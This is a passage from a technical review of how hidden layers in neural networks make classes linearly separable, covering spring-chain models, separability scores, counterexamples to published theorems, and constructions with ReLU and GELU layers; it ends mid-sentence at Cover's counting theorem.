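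Without friction or noise, all the springs extend equally. With friction, a block moving to the right stops when the pull from its right exceeds the pull from its left by exactly the friction, μ. Each spring therefore ends up longer than the previous one by μ/k, where k is the springs' stiffness. For L blocks and L + 1 springs, the equilibrium formula of Shi and colleagues gives spring number l an extension of

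d_l = y/(L + 1) + (μ/k)(l − 1 − L/2).

The later springs carry more of the load, which corresponds to a concave curve.

Strong noise shakes the blocks in both directions, so friction against leftward movement matters too. If μ_R is the friction against rightward movement and μ_L the friction against leftward movement, the average resistance is (μ_R − μ_L)/2, and the difference between neighbouring springs becomes (μ_R − μ_L)/(2k). The table applies both formulas to three blocks and four springs, with y = 8 and k = 1.

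| μ_R | μ_L | Noise | Extensions of the four springs | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 2, 2, 2, 2 | straight |
| 0.5 | any | none | 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 | concave |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | strong | 2, 2, 2, 2 | straight |
| 0.5 | 1 | strong | 2.375, 2.125, 1.875, 1.625 | convex |

The model reproduces the whole phase diagram only if leftward friction is greater than rightward friction. Shi and colleagues justify this asymmetry by noting that noise such as dropout accumulates as data pass through a network, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest gradients. They do not derive the friction from the training equations, and they chose the spring settings to resemble the curves of real networks. The model also needs a limit on either the random forces or the running time. With Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, even weak noise eventually brings the chain to the same state as strong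 noise, though this takes exponentially long.

The model does fit the results for linear networks. Shi and colleagues trained a linear network on orthonormal data with small training steps and obtained a nearly straight curve, as the theorems predict. Larger steps or 10% dropout made the curve convex, so even linear networks depart from equal shares when training is noisy.

### Straight curves and test accuracy

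A chain of springs stretched to a given length stores the least elastic energy when all the springs extend equally. In the example above, the energy is 8 with equal extensions and 8.625 in the concave case. This led Shi and colleagues to ask whether networks with straight curves also do better on new images.

In the phase diagrams, test accuracy was highest where the curves were straightest. In one set of single runs on MNIST, a learning rate of 0.0001 gave a concave curve and 91.93% accuracy, 0.001 gave a nearly straight curve and 92.52%, and 0.01 gave a convex curve and 89.99%. The gain from straightening the concave curve was about 0.6 percentage points.

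They then tried to use the pattern to improve a network. They trained a network with six convolutional layers on MNIST without dropout until it converged, which produced a concave curve. At epoch 4,000 they introduced 5% dropout. Training resumed, the curve straightened, and test accuracy improved. At epoch 8,000 they raised dropout to 30%, which made the curve convex and lowered test accuracy.

Both changes went in the direction the theory predicts, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting, and a moderate amount often helps while too much hurts, so it could have changed the accuracy and the curve separately. An experiment to isolate the effect of the curve would have to straighten it without changing the amount of regularisation.

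Shi and colleagues also report exceptions. On CIFAR-10, when they used the learning rate to control noise, the most accurate networks had slightly concave curves. With larger training sets, the curves more often became wavy. In one 20-layer perceptron, the ratio stopped improving and even worsened between layers 14 and 18, so those layers contributed nothing to the separation.

These results suggest that equal shares are one of several possible outcomes of training, and that they appear when noise offsets the effect of nonlinearity. The learning rate helps control this balance, and He and Su chose it to give the straightest line. Their finding is therefore better understood as a pattern in suitably tuned networks than as a general law of trained classifiers.

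### Transformers

He and Su found that the law does not appear to hold in the language model BERT. They suggest that its layers may learn features of individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole sentences, which would make a sentence-level score unsuitable.

*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) adds indirect evidence that layers contribute unequally, as measured by linear probe accuracy. In transformers tested on three text classification datasets (SST-2, AG-News and TREC), probe accuracy peaked in the early-to-middle layers. The hidden-layer outputs aligned only in the final layers with the vectors that the model uses to score possible output words.

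That doesn't settle whether fuzziness falls by the same factor at each layer, because fuzziness can keep falling after probe accuracy has levelled off. A direct test would track the fuzziness of whole-sentence vectors in a transformer trained as a classifier until it fits its training data, over a range of learning rates and dropout levels.

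## Does separability rise with accuracy during training?

Zhang and colleagues followed each layer from epoch to epoch and propose that the separability of hidden-layer outputs rises and falls with training accuracy. They call this synchronicity and support it with training curves for eight types of network and a theorem about a single hidden layer. The theorem does not hold as stated. The curves show separability and accuracy rising together, but in other experiments the classes in some layers became less separated while the network kept improving.

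### The synchronicity theorem

The theorem compares a two-class network with one hidden layer before and after a weight update. It assumes that the new output weights give the highest possible accuracy on the new hidden-layer outputs. Under this assumption, training accuracy rises if and only if the "linear separability degree" of the hidden-layer outputs rises.

The theorem doesn't define this degree, but the proof counts how many points a hyperplane can classify correctly, which suggests that it means the best linear accuracy. Under that reading, one direction of the theorem is true. If the best linear accuracy rises, the new network reaches an accuracy above the old best, which the old network could not have exceeded, so the network's accuracy rises too.

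Accuracy can rise while separability falls, because the earlier output weights may have been poor. Suppose the XOR network from the first section, whose hidden layer makes the classes linearly separable, has an output layer that assigns every point to class 0. Its accuracy is 1/2. Changing the hidden layer to copy the two inputs, and then choosing the best output weights, raises accuracy to 3/4. But the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach on the hidden-layer outputs falls from 1 to 3/4.

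The theorem would hold if it required the output weights to be optimal before the update as well as after it. But it would then be almost trivial, because each network's accuracy would by definition equal the best accuracy a linear classifier can achieve on its hidden-layer outputs.

Even this repaired version fails for the scores that Zhang and colleagues propose. Suppose a hidden layer has one unit, and an update changes its outputs for eight images as follows:

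| | Class A | Class B | Best linear accuracy | LS* | LS1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 5, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| After | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

A single ReLU unit can produce both rows if the eight input vectors are linearly independent. After the update, the best cut misclassifies one point instead of two, so accuracy rises. But the misclassified point lies behind all of class B, which puts four pairs in the wrong order instead of three, so LS* falls. LS1 falls further because it also depends on how far apart the wrongly ordered points are.

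The theorem also does not cover earlier layers in a deeper network. If the first of two hidden layers copies the XOR inputs and training changes only the second, accuracy can rise from 3/4 to 1 while the first layer's separability stays the same.

### The training curves

Zhang and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 and scored the hidden layers, including the earlier ones, after each epoch.

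| Networks | Training images | Images scored |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, a small convolutional network, a deep belief network | 2,000 | the same 2,000 |
| ResNet-20, VGGNet, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, a vision transformer | all 10,000 in the two classes | 500 |

The perceptrons had five or ten hidden layers, with either ReLU or sigmoid activations. Zhang and colleagues report that LS1 rose in each hidden layer or main block as training accuracy rose. When LS1 fluctuated, training and test accuracy fluctuated at nearby epochs. In the shallower networks, larger fluctuations in LS1 came with larger fluctuations in accuracy. Layers closer to the output had higher scores, and after a few epochs most hidden layers scored higher than the raw images. The results were much the same for LS0 and LS2, and in an experiment with ten perceptrons that each separated one MNIST digit from the rest.

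The mean-difference shortcut measures separation along the line between the class means, not the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach, so these curves do not test the theorem.

For the last hidden layer, the way gradient descent works may explain why the class means move apart as accuracy rises. Suppose the network computes the probability of class A from w·h + b, where h is the last hidden layer's output. To reduce the log loss, gradient descent would move h in the direction of w for an image in class A, and in the opposite direction for an image in class B. It can move h only indirectly, by changing weights that all the images share, but this still tends to separate the class means as it corrects errors. It does not follow that the means will also separate in earlier layers.

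Zhang and colleagues judge the agreement by eye from plots and report no correlations. A correlation between the two curves would not be enough to show that they agree, since any two quantities that rise during training are correlated. Suppose accuracy gains 12, 6, 12, 6 and 12 percentage points over five epochs, while LS1 gains 0.06, 0.12, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.06. The curves have a correlation of 0.98, even though their changes from one epoch to the next have a correlation of −1.

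A quantitative test would therefore use held-out images to correlate epoch-to-epoch changes in LS1 with those in accuracy, separately for each layer and over several training runs. It would check whether LS1 moves before, with or after accuracy. It would also need to track another quantity for comparison, such as the size of each weight update, because one unusually large step could disturb every layer and the accuracy at once.

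Close agreement between the separability score and training accuracy would also make the score less useful in practice. The 2026 journal version presents the measures as a tool for real-time monitoring, but training accuracy is already available with almost no extra computation, so monitoring hidden layers adds information only when their scores depart from it. A score can also stop changing long before training ends. In Wei and colleagues' vision transformer, for example, 177 of 200 classes were certified as linearly separable after each block's activation at both epoch 20 and epoch 200.

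Schilling and colleagues compared finished networks rather than epochs within a training run. Across 15-layer perceptrons trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, better GDV in the final layer was associated with higher test accuracy. But the three datasets differ greatly in difficulty, and an easy dataset would improve both measures. The association is therefore weak evidence about whether GDV and accuracy improve together during a single training run.

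Linear probes provide evidence that separability does not always rise with accuracy during training. In *The Confusion is Real*, probe accuracy rose steadily in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 for 71 epochs, but it fell later in training in the early blocks of the vision transformer EffVit. Probe accuracy was measured on held-out images, so the training images may have remained separable.

### Pretraining without labels

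Deep belief networks offer a different test because much of their training doesn't use labels. Such a network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each learning to model the patterns it receives from the layer below. The layers train one at a time, and fine-tuning can then use labels to adjust the whole network.

Zhang and colleagues gave each hidden layer 100 updates of this label-free pretraining. Separability fell below that of the raw images, while training and test accuracy stayed near 0.5. Fine-tuning then quickly raised both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low separability to the lack of labels, and suggest that accuracy near 0.5 reflects "randomness and diversity" that helps the later stage. A simpler explanation for the accuracy is that pretraining had not yet adjusted the output layer, and an untrained output layer would be right about half the time on two classes of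 equal size.

Schilling and colleagues found nearly the opposite on MNIST. They trained a deep belief network without labels, and its GDV improved from layer to layer for about 30 layers, then slowly worsened. The curve was almost the same whether the layers had constant or decreasing widths. As a check, they ran the network backwards from each layer to reconstruct a typical image of each digit. These images became clearer up to about layer 30 and then blurrier.

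They suggest that the layers compress the data into fewer effective dimensions, which brings similar images together. They think that beyond layer 30 the network begins to merge digits it had kept apart. As evidence, they note that GDV did not worsen at the end when they used only a subset of the digits.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Schilling and colleagues |
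|---|---|---|
| Images | photographs of aeroplanes and cars | handwritten digits |
| Scores | LS0, LS1 and LS2 along the mean-difference direction | GDV |
| Depth | small network | more than 30 layers |

Depth is the least likely explanation, since GDV was already improving in the first layers. The choice of images probably matters more. Label-free training can group images that look alike, but this helps separate the classes only if images of the same class resemble each other. Schilling and colleagues found that GDV improved faster for the easily distinguished digits 0, 1 and 6 than for 4, 7 and 9, which have similar shapes. With photographs, training may group images more by background or overall colour than by whether they show a plane or a car.

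Training for only 100 updates may also have contributed. When Schilling and colleagues passed artificial datasets through random weights and a sigmoid activation, GDV worsened by 0.011 on average, so a barely trained layer could reduce separation slightly. The activation alone can have the opposite effect. Multiplying every coordinate by ten before applying the sigmoid improved GDV by 0.031 on average, without any learning.

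Different scores can also give conflicting results for the same layer. Suppose class A consists of the numbers 10 to 19 and class B of 0 to 9. The next layer gathers the points into two tight clusters, at 1 and 0, but puts one point from each class in the wrong cluster.

| | GDV | LS1 | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| After | −0.62 | 0.98 | 0.9 |

GDV improves because the clusters are tighter, while the other two scores worsen because of the misplaced points. Compression without labels could easily misplace points in this way. Computing both groups' scores on the same pretrained network, for both sets of images, would show how much of the conflict comes from the scores and how much from the data.

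### Classes that separate and then move closer again

Even when training uses labels, the classes in a hidden layer can separate early and later move partly back together. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to distinguish odd from even digits in 8,192 MNIST images. They call the set of hidden-layer outputs for one class a class manifold.

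After rescaling every output vector to length 1, they measured the distance D between the two class means and the radius R of each class. For a class of n points,

R² = (1/2n²) Σ ‖x − y‖²,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of points in the class. This equals the average squared distance from the class mean. Because the vectors have length 1, it also equals 1 − ‖mean‖², so R is 0 when they all point the same way and 1 when they cancel out. If the classes have equal sizes and radii R₊ and R₋, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread is 2(R₊² + R₋²)/D².

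During the first 12 to 15 epochs, the class radii shrank and the distance between the class means grew. Both trends then slowly reversed, although the classes remained more compact and further apart than before training. Average training error fell throughout, so accuracy kept rising after the reversal while separation, as measured by spread, declined.

The epoch of the inversion varied with the optimiser, but the training error at that point was nearly constant, at about 10% for this task. Ciceri and colleagues call the roughly 800 images that the network still misclassified at the inversion "stragglers". About 85% of them were the same in two runs from different random starting weights, against 9% expected by chance. To find out what caused the reversal, Ciceri and colleagues retrained the network on altered data:

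| Change to the training data | Does the inversion remain? |
|---|---|
| Random labels | no |
| Stragglers removed | no |
| The same number of random images removed | yes |
| Only images still misclassified at a later epoch removed | yes |

They propose that the network first separates most of the images, which are easy, and must then give up some of that overall separation to classify the remaining, harder images correctly. The eight-point example above shows the same kind of trade-off, with one fewer error but a larger spread and closer means.

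The inversion also appeared on Fashion-MNIST and a set of Japanese characters. It appeared on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network, though the radius changed by only about 0.03. It also appeared in a four-layer network with no activation functions. The hidden layers of such a network cannot raise the best linear accuracy above that of the raw images, so the rise and fall of R and D can't be used to measure that accuracy.

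Ciceri and colleagues interpret the inversion as a balance between separating the training classes and learning features that generalise. Removing the stragglers raised test error much more than removing the same number of random images. But when they added strong noise to the test images, removing the stragglers reduced test error. They conclude that some stragglers are exceptionally helpful for generalisation and others exceptionally harmful.

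This shows that the stragglers affect generalisation, but it does not show that moving the classes closer together affects it, because removing images changes both what the network can learn and the geometry of its hidden layer. A more direct test would keep all the images and add a penalty that stops the radii from growing after the inversion.

The result may also be specific to early layers. Ciceri and colleagues measured only the first hidden layer, even in their deeper networks, and they report different patterns closer to the output. He and Su found that fuzziness at the last hidden layer kept falling until late in training.

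## How do activations, width and depth make classes more separable?

An affine map cannot make classes more linearly separable, so any gain within a layer comes from its activation. The affine map still matters because it determines where the activation bends the data. Several theories describe which bends improve separability and how many units or layers are needed to produce them. Most prove that a suitable layer exists but don't show that training will find it.

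### Folding

In *Origami in N dimensions*, Keup and Helias (2022) argue that ReLU networks create separability mainly by folding the data into dimensions the data do not yet occupy. A ReLU unit flattens everything on one side of a hyperplane, so it can change a point in the middle of the data only by also changing every point further out in the same direction. Even with this constraint, an extra dimension makes it possible to separate a class that another class surrounds.

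Suppose class A is the point 0 on a line and class B consists of −2 and 2. A single ReLU unit cannot separate them, because its output cannot both rise and fall along the line. Two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), map 0 to (0,0), 2 to (2,0) and −2 to (0,2). This folds the original line into an L with class A at the corner, so the line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates the classes.

Three units can do the same for a disc inside a ring. Let their weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and let each bias be 1. The weight vectors sum to zero, so the three pre-activation values sum to 3 at every point. Inside a triangle around the centre, all three are positive, so ReLU leaves the sum at 3. Outside the triangle, at least one is negative, and replacing it with zero raises the sum. At (0,−3), for example, the values −2, 2.5 and 2.5 become 0, 2.5 and 2.5, which sum to 5. A threshold just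 above 3 separates the triangle from most of the ring.

Keup and Helias trained a network with three hidden units on this task, and it correctly classified all the inner points and 96.8% of the outer points. They note that N + 1 units solve the N-dimensional version approximately. N + 1 is the smallest number of flat faces that can enclose a region in N dimensions.

Depth makes folding more efficient because each layer can fold a shape that earlier layers have already folded. Suppose the points 0 to 8 on a line alternate between two classes. Two ReLU units can compute |x − 4| as ReLU(x − 4) + ReLU(4 − x), which folds the line at 4 and places 0 on top of 8, 1 on top of 7, and so on. Two more layers can fold the result at 2 and then at 1.

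| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| After folding at 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| After folding at 2 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| After folding at 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three layers of two units can separate nine points on a line whose classes alternate, while a network with a single hidden layer needs at least seven units. With H units, the single-layer network's output along the line has at most H + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the decision threshold only once, and nine alternating points require eight crossings. For 1,025 alternating points, ten layers of two units are enough, while a single layer needs at least 1,023 units. Few real datasets alternate so regularly, so this is an extreme case of the advantage of depth.

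Keup and Helias looked for folds in networks trained to recognise poker hands. Each hand is a list of ten numbers, and a linear classifier does little better than chance on this task. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. If a unit folds a class usefully, its pre-activation values for that class should form two peaks, with few values near the crease at zero. For many units in the trained networks, the distribution of these values had several peaks, while in untrained networks the distributions were close to a bell curve. Switching off ten units with pronounced peaks reduced accuracy much more than switching off ten others.

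These units are clearly important to the network, but their peaks don't prove that it works by folding. A class made of two distant clusters would also produce two peaks in any unit whose weight vector points from one cluster to the other.

### Moving means apart or shrinking classes

A layer can raise the Fisher ratio by moving the class means apart or by concentrating each class around its mean. Zarka and colleagues analyse both mechanisms, using a different activation for each.

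Zarka and colleagues move the class means apart with pairs of ReLU units that have opposite weights, as in the folding example. A pair loses no information, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. If the layer contains enough pairs to recover every input coordinate, a linear classifier on its outputs can reproduce any linear classifier on its inputs. The lowest error a linear classifier can achieve therefore cannot rise, and Zarka and colleagues prove that their multiclass Fisher ratio cannot fall.

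The two-class Fisher ratio F can rise even from zero. Suppose u follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. The sum of the paired outputs is |u|, which averages 0.80 in the first class and 2.39 in the second, so F rises from 0 to 0.70.

Zarka and colleagues concentrate the classes with soft-thresholding, which moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets those smaller than λ in magnitude to zero. They model each class as a mixture of Gaussian clouds whose centres have only a few large coordinates. Under this model, soft-thresholding removes most of the noise around the centres and moves the class means only slightly. But the bound on the remaining within-class spread includes twice the original spread of the centres, so it guarantees a reduction only when noise makes up most of the original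 spread.

Less spread does not always mean a higher Fisher ratio. Let class A be the four points (5 ± 1, ±1) and class B the four points (−5 ± 1, ±1), and apply soft-thresholding with λ = 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance within each class | 2 | 1 |
| Distance between class means | 10 | 8 |
| Tr(SS_w)/Tr(SS_b) | 0.08 | 0.0625 |
| Highest F | 50 | 32 |

The operation removes all the spread in the second coordinate, which does not distinguish the classes. In the first coordinate, it brings the class means closer together without reducing the spread, so the best F falls. Zarka and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not determine how much the Fisher ratio changes.

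They compared the activations on images by training a single layer followed by a linear classifier:

| Representation | MNIST error | MNIST Fisher ratio | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.4% | 19 | 60.5% | 6.7 |
| Absolute value | 1.3% | 68 | 28.1% | 15 |
| Soft-thresholding | 1.4% | 69 | 34.8% | 13 |
| ReLU with a threshold | 1.3% | 67 | 26.5% | 16 |

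MNIST digits are centred, so their class means already differ and reducing the spread within each class is enough to separate them. In CIFAR-10, objects appear in different positions, which makes the class means similar. Activations that can move the means apart therefore have an advantage on CIFAR-10.

The hidden units in this experiment had no learned biases, which limits what width can achieve. Suppose class A contains 1 and 3 and class B contains 2. For positive inputs, every ReLU unit without a bias outputs a multiple of x, so the three points stay on a straight line with class B between the two points of class A, however many units the layer has. With a bias, the units x and ReLU(x − 2) map the points to (1,0), (2,0) and (3,1), and h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 on class A and 2 on class B. More generally, Zarka and colleagues prove that if all units share a fixed threshold and have weight vectors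 of length at most 1, the error on some two-class problem is at least 25% at every width.

### What constructed and random layers can guarantee

With freely chosen weights and biases, ReLU layers can separate any two finite sets that have no point in common. An, Boussaid and Bennamoun (2015) gave such constructions in *How Can Deep Rectifier Networks Achieve Linear Separability and Preserve Distances?*

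One hidden layer can make classes A and B linearly separable if no point of B lies in the convex hull of A. B can then be divided into groups that can each be separated from A by a hyperplane, and each group gets a ReLU unit that is positive on the group and zero on A. The layer maps all of A to the origin and gives every point of B at least one positive coordinate, so the sum of the coordinates separates the classes. For XOR, the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) do this.

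If classes A and B each have points inside the other's convex hull, two layers are enough to make them linearly separable. We can divide A into L₁ groups and B into L₂ groups so that no A group's hull touches a B group's hull. The first layer has L₁ × L₂ units, one for each pair of groups, and each unit is zero on its A group and positive on its B group. The second layer has L₁ units, and each can combine the first layer's outputs to be positive on one A group and zero on all of B.

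In the worst case, every group is a single point and the layer has in effect memorised the data, so it may not separate new points from the same classes. An and colleagues therefore also designed layers that nearly preserve distances, so that a wide margin in the last layer corresponds to a wide margin around the curved boundary in the input space.

Wide layers can separate classes even with random weights. Wei and colleagues list two 2022 results, by Dirksen and colleagues and by Ghosal and colleagues, in which random layers separate classes by a margin with high probability. In the Dirksen result, the required width depends on the shape of the classes, including how many small balls it takes to cover them.

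Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, relate the width a layer needs to the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways points of a class can vary. They model each class as a low-dimensional flat subspace through the origin. A single layer with random Gaussian weights and units that square their inputs then makes the classes linearly separable with high probability. The required width is polynomial in the dimension of the subspaces and need not grow with the number of input coordinates.

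Suppose two classes occupy r-dimensional subspaces that meet only at the origin. Some quadratic function is positive on one subspace and negative on the other, except at the origin. Together the subspaces span 2r dimensions, where a function made only of quadratic terms has r(2r + 1) coefficients. With probability 1, weighted sums of the outputs of r(2r + 1) squaring units with random Gaussian weights can reproduce any such function, which makes the classes linearly separable except at the origin. For r = 10, 210 units are enough, whether each input has 784 coordinates or 150,528.

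Image classes are not flat subspaces, since turning a photograph into its negative can change its class. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the width that a real classifier needs, though it suggests why the necessary width might depend on intrinsic dimension.

### Two theorems that fail

Zhang and colleagues also state theorems on how activations and network size affect the MD-LSMs, their scores based on the differences between points of opposite classes. Theorem 11 in their 2023 preprint gives a condition under which an activation moves a difference to the other side of a hyperplane. For an activation σ and a unit whose inputs for the two points are x and y, they define

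F_σ(x, y) = [σ″(x) − σ″(y)](x − y) / [σ′(x) + σ′(y)].

This quantity depends on the activation's curvature and is unrelated to the Fisher ratio. By the theorem, the difference changes sign if F_σ exceeds 2 for every unit in the layer.

A single sigmoid unit is a counterexample. For the inputs 8 and 3, F_σ is about 4.5, so the two points should change order. But the outputs are 0.9997 and 0.953, which are in the same order as the inputs, because an increasing activation cannot change the order of two points along a single unit.

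The error comes from the proof's Taylor approximation, which is accurate only when the two inputs are close. In the example, it gives an output difference of −0.14, while the true difference is +0.047. For close inputs, F_σ is roughly σ‴(x)(x − y)²/(2σ′(x)), which tends to zero as they get closer. For a sigmoid, the condition can therefore hold only when the inputs are far apart, where the approximation is unreliable.

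Activations can reverse the sign of the projected difference between two points when units contribute to it with opposite signs. Suppose two sigmoid units receive the inputs (6, 1) for a point of class A and (3, −1) for a point of class B, and the hyperplane's normal vector is (1, −1). Before the activation, the projected difference is 3 − 2 = 1. Afterwards it is 0.045 − 0.462 = −0.417, because the first unit is near its maximum and the second is not. F_σ is 2.4 for the first unit but −0.9 for the second, so the theorem's condition does not cover this case.

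Theorem 12 concerns width. It states that the probability that a random layer with H units raises LS2 is at most

H × exp(−LS2²/(8s²)),

where LS2 is the score before the layer and s² is a bound on the size of a random matrix Ω. Zhang and colleagues conclude that wider layers are more likely to improve separability. But an upper limit that rises with H doesn't imply that the probability itself rises. If the limit is 0.1 for 100 units and 1 for 1,000 units, the true probability could be zero in both cases.

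The theorem's assumptions imply that LS2 is almost always zero after the layer. LS2 after the layer equals the trace of Ω, and the theorem assumes that the mean of Ω is the zero matrix, so the average LS2 is zero. Ω has no negative eigenvalues, so LS2 is never negative. It must therefore be zero for almost every choice of random weights, which means that such a layer cannot improve the score.

The corollary on depth makes the same assumption for every layer. Its upper limit becomes the number of layers times the number of units, which is at least 1 and so doesn't constrain a probability. Zhang and colleagues would want an upper limit on the chance of *no* improvement that falls as the layer gets wider, and they acknowledge that they don't have one. These objections apply to the 2026 journal version only where it keeps the same statements.

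Their experiments do not fill the gap for width, because they compare layers within a network rather than networks of different widths.

Adding units to a layer while keeping the existing ones cannot lower its best linear accuracy, because a hyperplane can give the new units zero weight. The same holds for the exact LS*, LS0, LS1 and LS2, but not for scores along the mean-difference direction. A layer that is too narrow may still be less separable than its input. If the layer includes paired ReLU units for every input coordinate, its best linear accuracy is at least as high as the input's, however many other units are added.

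### When does an activation raise D-LSM?

The constructions by An and colleagues separate the classes completely. Wei and colleagues also analyse partial gains, using D-LSM, which counts the points of class B that remain in a half-space containing all of class A. Their theorems cover activations that multiply an input t by a gate between 0 and 1 that never decreases as t rises. These include ReLU, whose gate jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, and GELU and SiLU, which have smooth gates and can output slightly negative numbers.

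The first theorem keeps the direction of the best half-space before the activation and bounds how far along it each point could lie afterward. These bounds determine a new boundary that is certain to keep all of A inside the half-space. If the new half-space is also certain to exclude every point of B that the old one excluded, plus r more, D-LSM rises by at least r/|A|.

Five points show how this works for ReLU:

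| Point | Class | x₁ + x₂ | After ReLU | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | A | −1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −2) | A | −1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | A | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (0, 0) | B | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | B | −2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Before ReLU, the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 contains all of A and excludes (−1,−1). Any half-plane that contains A must also contain (0,0), the average of A's three points, so D-LSM is 2/3. After ReLU, the half-plane h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1 contains all of A and neither point of B, so D-LSM is 1. The gain of 1/3 is exactly what the theorem guarantees for one newly excluded point.

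The position of the data matters as much as the activation. If an affine map first subtracts 1.5 from every coordinate, D-LSM stays at 2/3. ReLU then sends all five points to (0,0), and the score falls to 1/3.

Wei and colleagues tested the theorem on a larger version of this arrangement. Class A had 40 points near the same three positions, and class B had 16 points in the triangle between them and 24 outside it, for a D-LSM of 0.6. They shifted and rescaled the points in 102 ways before applying each activation. With different random datasets, this gave 18,360 cases.

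| Activation | Share of newly excluded points that the theorem certifies | Share of cases in which D-LSM falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% | 17.6% |
| GELU | 9–26% | about 4% |
| SiLU | 7–17% | about 3% |

The ranges cover three ways of spreading the inner points. The condition for preserving old exclusions held in 8,202 cases, and the gain was never smaller than the theorem guarantees. In 5,841 cases, the theorem guaranteed a gain even though the classes did not become fully separable. For GELU and SiLU, its bounds are too loose to predict most of the improvement. ReLU lowered the score most often because three of the 17 shifts put most or all of the points where it outputs zero.

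### Building the helpful affine map

A second theorem constructs an affine map that prepares the data for the activation. It applies when some points of B lie in a narrow strip, or "tube", that contains no points of A. In Wei and colleagues' main example, the ten points of A form two columns at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, with x₂ between −1 and 1. Four points of B lie between the columns, with x₁ between −0.15 and 0.15, and six more lie above, with x₂ of at least 2.5. Any half-plane that contains A also contains the four middle points, so D-LSM is 0.6.

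The affine map sends each point to three coordinates:

5(x₂ − 1), 2x₁ and −2x₁.

Consider the first coordinate minus the other two. Before the activation, the last two cancel and leave 5(x₂ − 1), which distinguishes only the upper points of B from A. After ReLU, they add up to 2|x₁| instead, and the combination becomes

ReLU(5(x₂ − 1)) − 2|x₁|.

This equals −2 on all of A, at least −0.3 on the middle points of B, and at least 3.5 on the upper points. A threshold at −1 therefore separates the classes, and D-LSM rises from 0.6 to 1 with a width of three. GELU and SiLU give the same result.

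The general theorem can combine several strips. With m strips in d dimensions, a width of 2m + d + 1 − q is enough, where q is the number of independent directions among the normals of the strips and the original boundary. A width of 2m + d + 1 is therefore always enough, and a larger q reduces the number of units needed for the construction. In the example, m is 1 and both d and q are 2, so three units are enough. Adding more points of B to the same strip increases the guaranteed gain without requiring more units.

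For smooth activations, the strip must be narrower relative to its distance from A, because the theorem guarantees only that these activations output at least half of each positive input. A multiclass version combines the constructions for all classes in one shared layer. Wei and colleagues ran 600 randomised tests of the two-class construction, and all reached a D-LSM of 1.

For a family of similar datasets, An and colleagues' general construction uses two layers, of widths four and two. The strip construction needs only one layer of three units, because it relies on a particular geometry. Neither result shows that gradient descent would find these weights.

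### A transformer on Tiny ImageNet

Wei and colleagues examined a trained ViT-S/32, a small vision transformer, on the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, which cover 200 classes. Each of the model's 12 blocks applies an affine map that expands 384 numbers to 1,536 at each of 50 positions, then applies GELU. They combined all positions into one vector per image, with 19,200 numbers before the expansion and 76,800 after it. They then estimated D-LSM for each class against all the others.

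The table gives the number of classes that the estimates certify as linearly separable before and after GELU, averaged over five searches:

| Block | Epoch 0 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 65 | 6 → 177 | 7 → 177 |
| 2 | 8 → 99 | 174 → 177 | 173 → 177 |
| 3–12 | 16–47 → 101–111 | 177 → 177 | 177 → 177 |

The estimates are lower bounds, so the jump from 6 to 177 in the first block at epoch 20 does not prove that GELU made 171 more classes separable. In the second block at the same epoch, the search certified about 55 classes as separable before the affine expansion and 174 after it. The expansion cannot change the true score, so the search had at first missed about 119 classes that were already separable.

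Some of the increase occurs without training. At epoch 0, GELU raised the number of certificates in the first block from 0 to 65, which fits the theorems on random layers. The affine expansion alone confines the outputs to a flat set of 19,200 dimensions, even though each vector has 76,800 coordinates, and the activation allows them to spread into more dimensions.

At both later epochs, the 23 classes without a certificate after GELU have the same estimates at every block. In total, the best boundaries for those classes let in 40 images from other classes. A likely explanation is that the dataset contains about 20 pairs of identical images with different labels. For each pair, the boundary of each class would let in one image from the other, and the network would have to misclassify one of the two images. Twenty errors in 100,000 images would give an accuracy of 99.98%, which is the training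 accuracy that Wei and colleagues report. If this explanation is right, no activation, width or depth could raise the number of classes with a certificate above 177.

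## When does a high score say little about what a layer has learned?

A layer can have a high separability score without having learned anything. A few hundred points in a few thousand dimensions are nearly always linearly separable, whatever their labels. A counting theorem from the 1960s gives the number of dimensions that is enough by itself to make a given number of points separable. Layers with random weights can also separate classes.

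### Cover's counting theorem

N points can receive two labels in 2^N ways. The theorem, which Thomas Cover published in its best-known form in 1965, counts how many of these labellings a hyperplane can separate. It assumes that the points are in general position, so that no line contains three of them, no plane contains four, and so on up to hyperplanes, which contain at most d of them in d dimensions. The number of separable labellings is then

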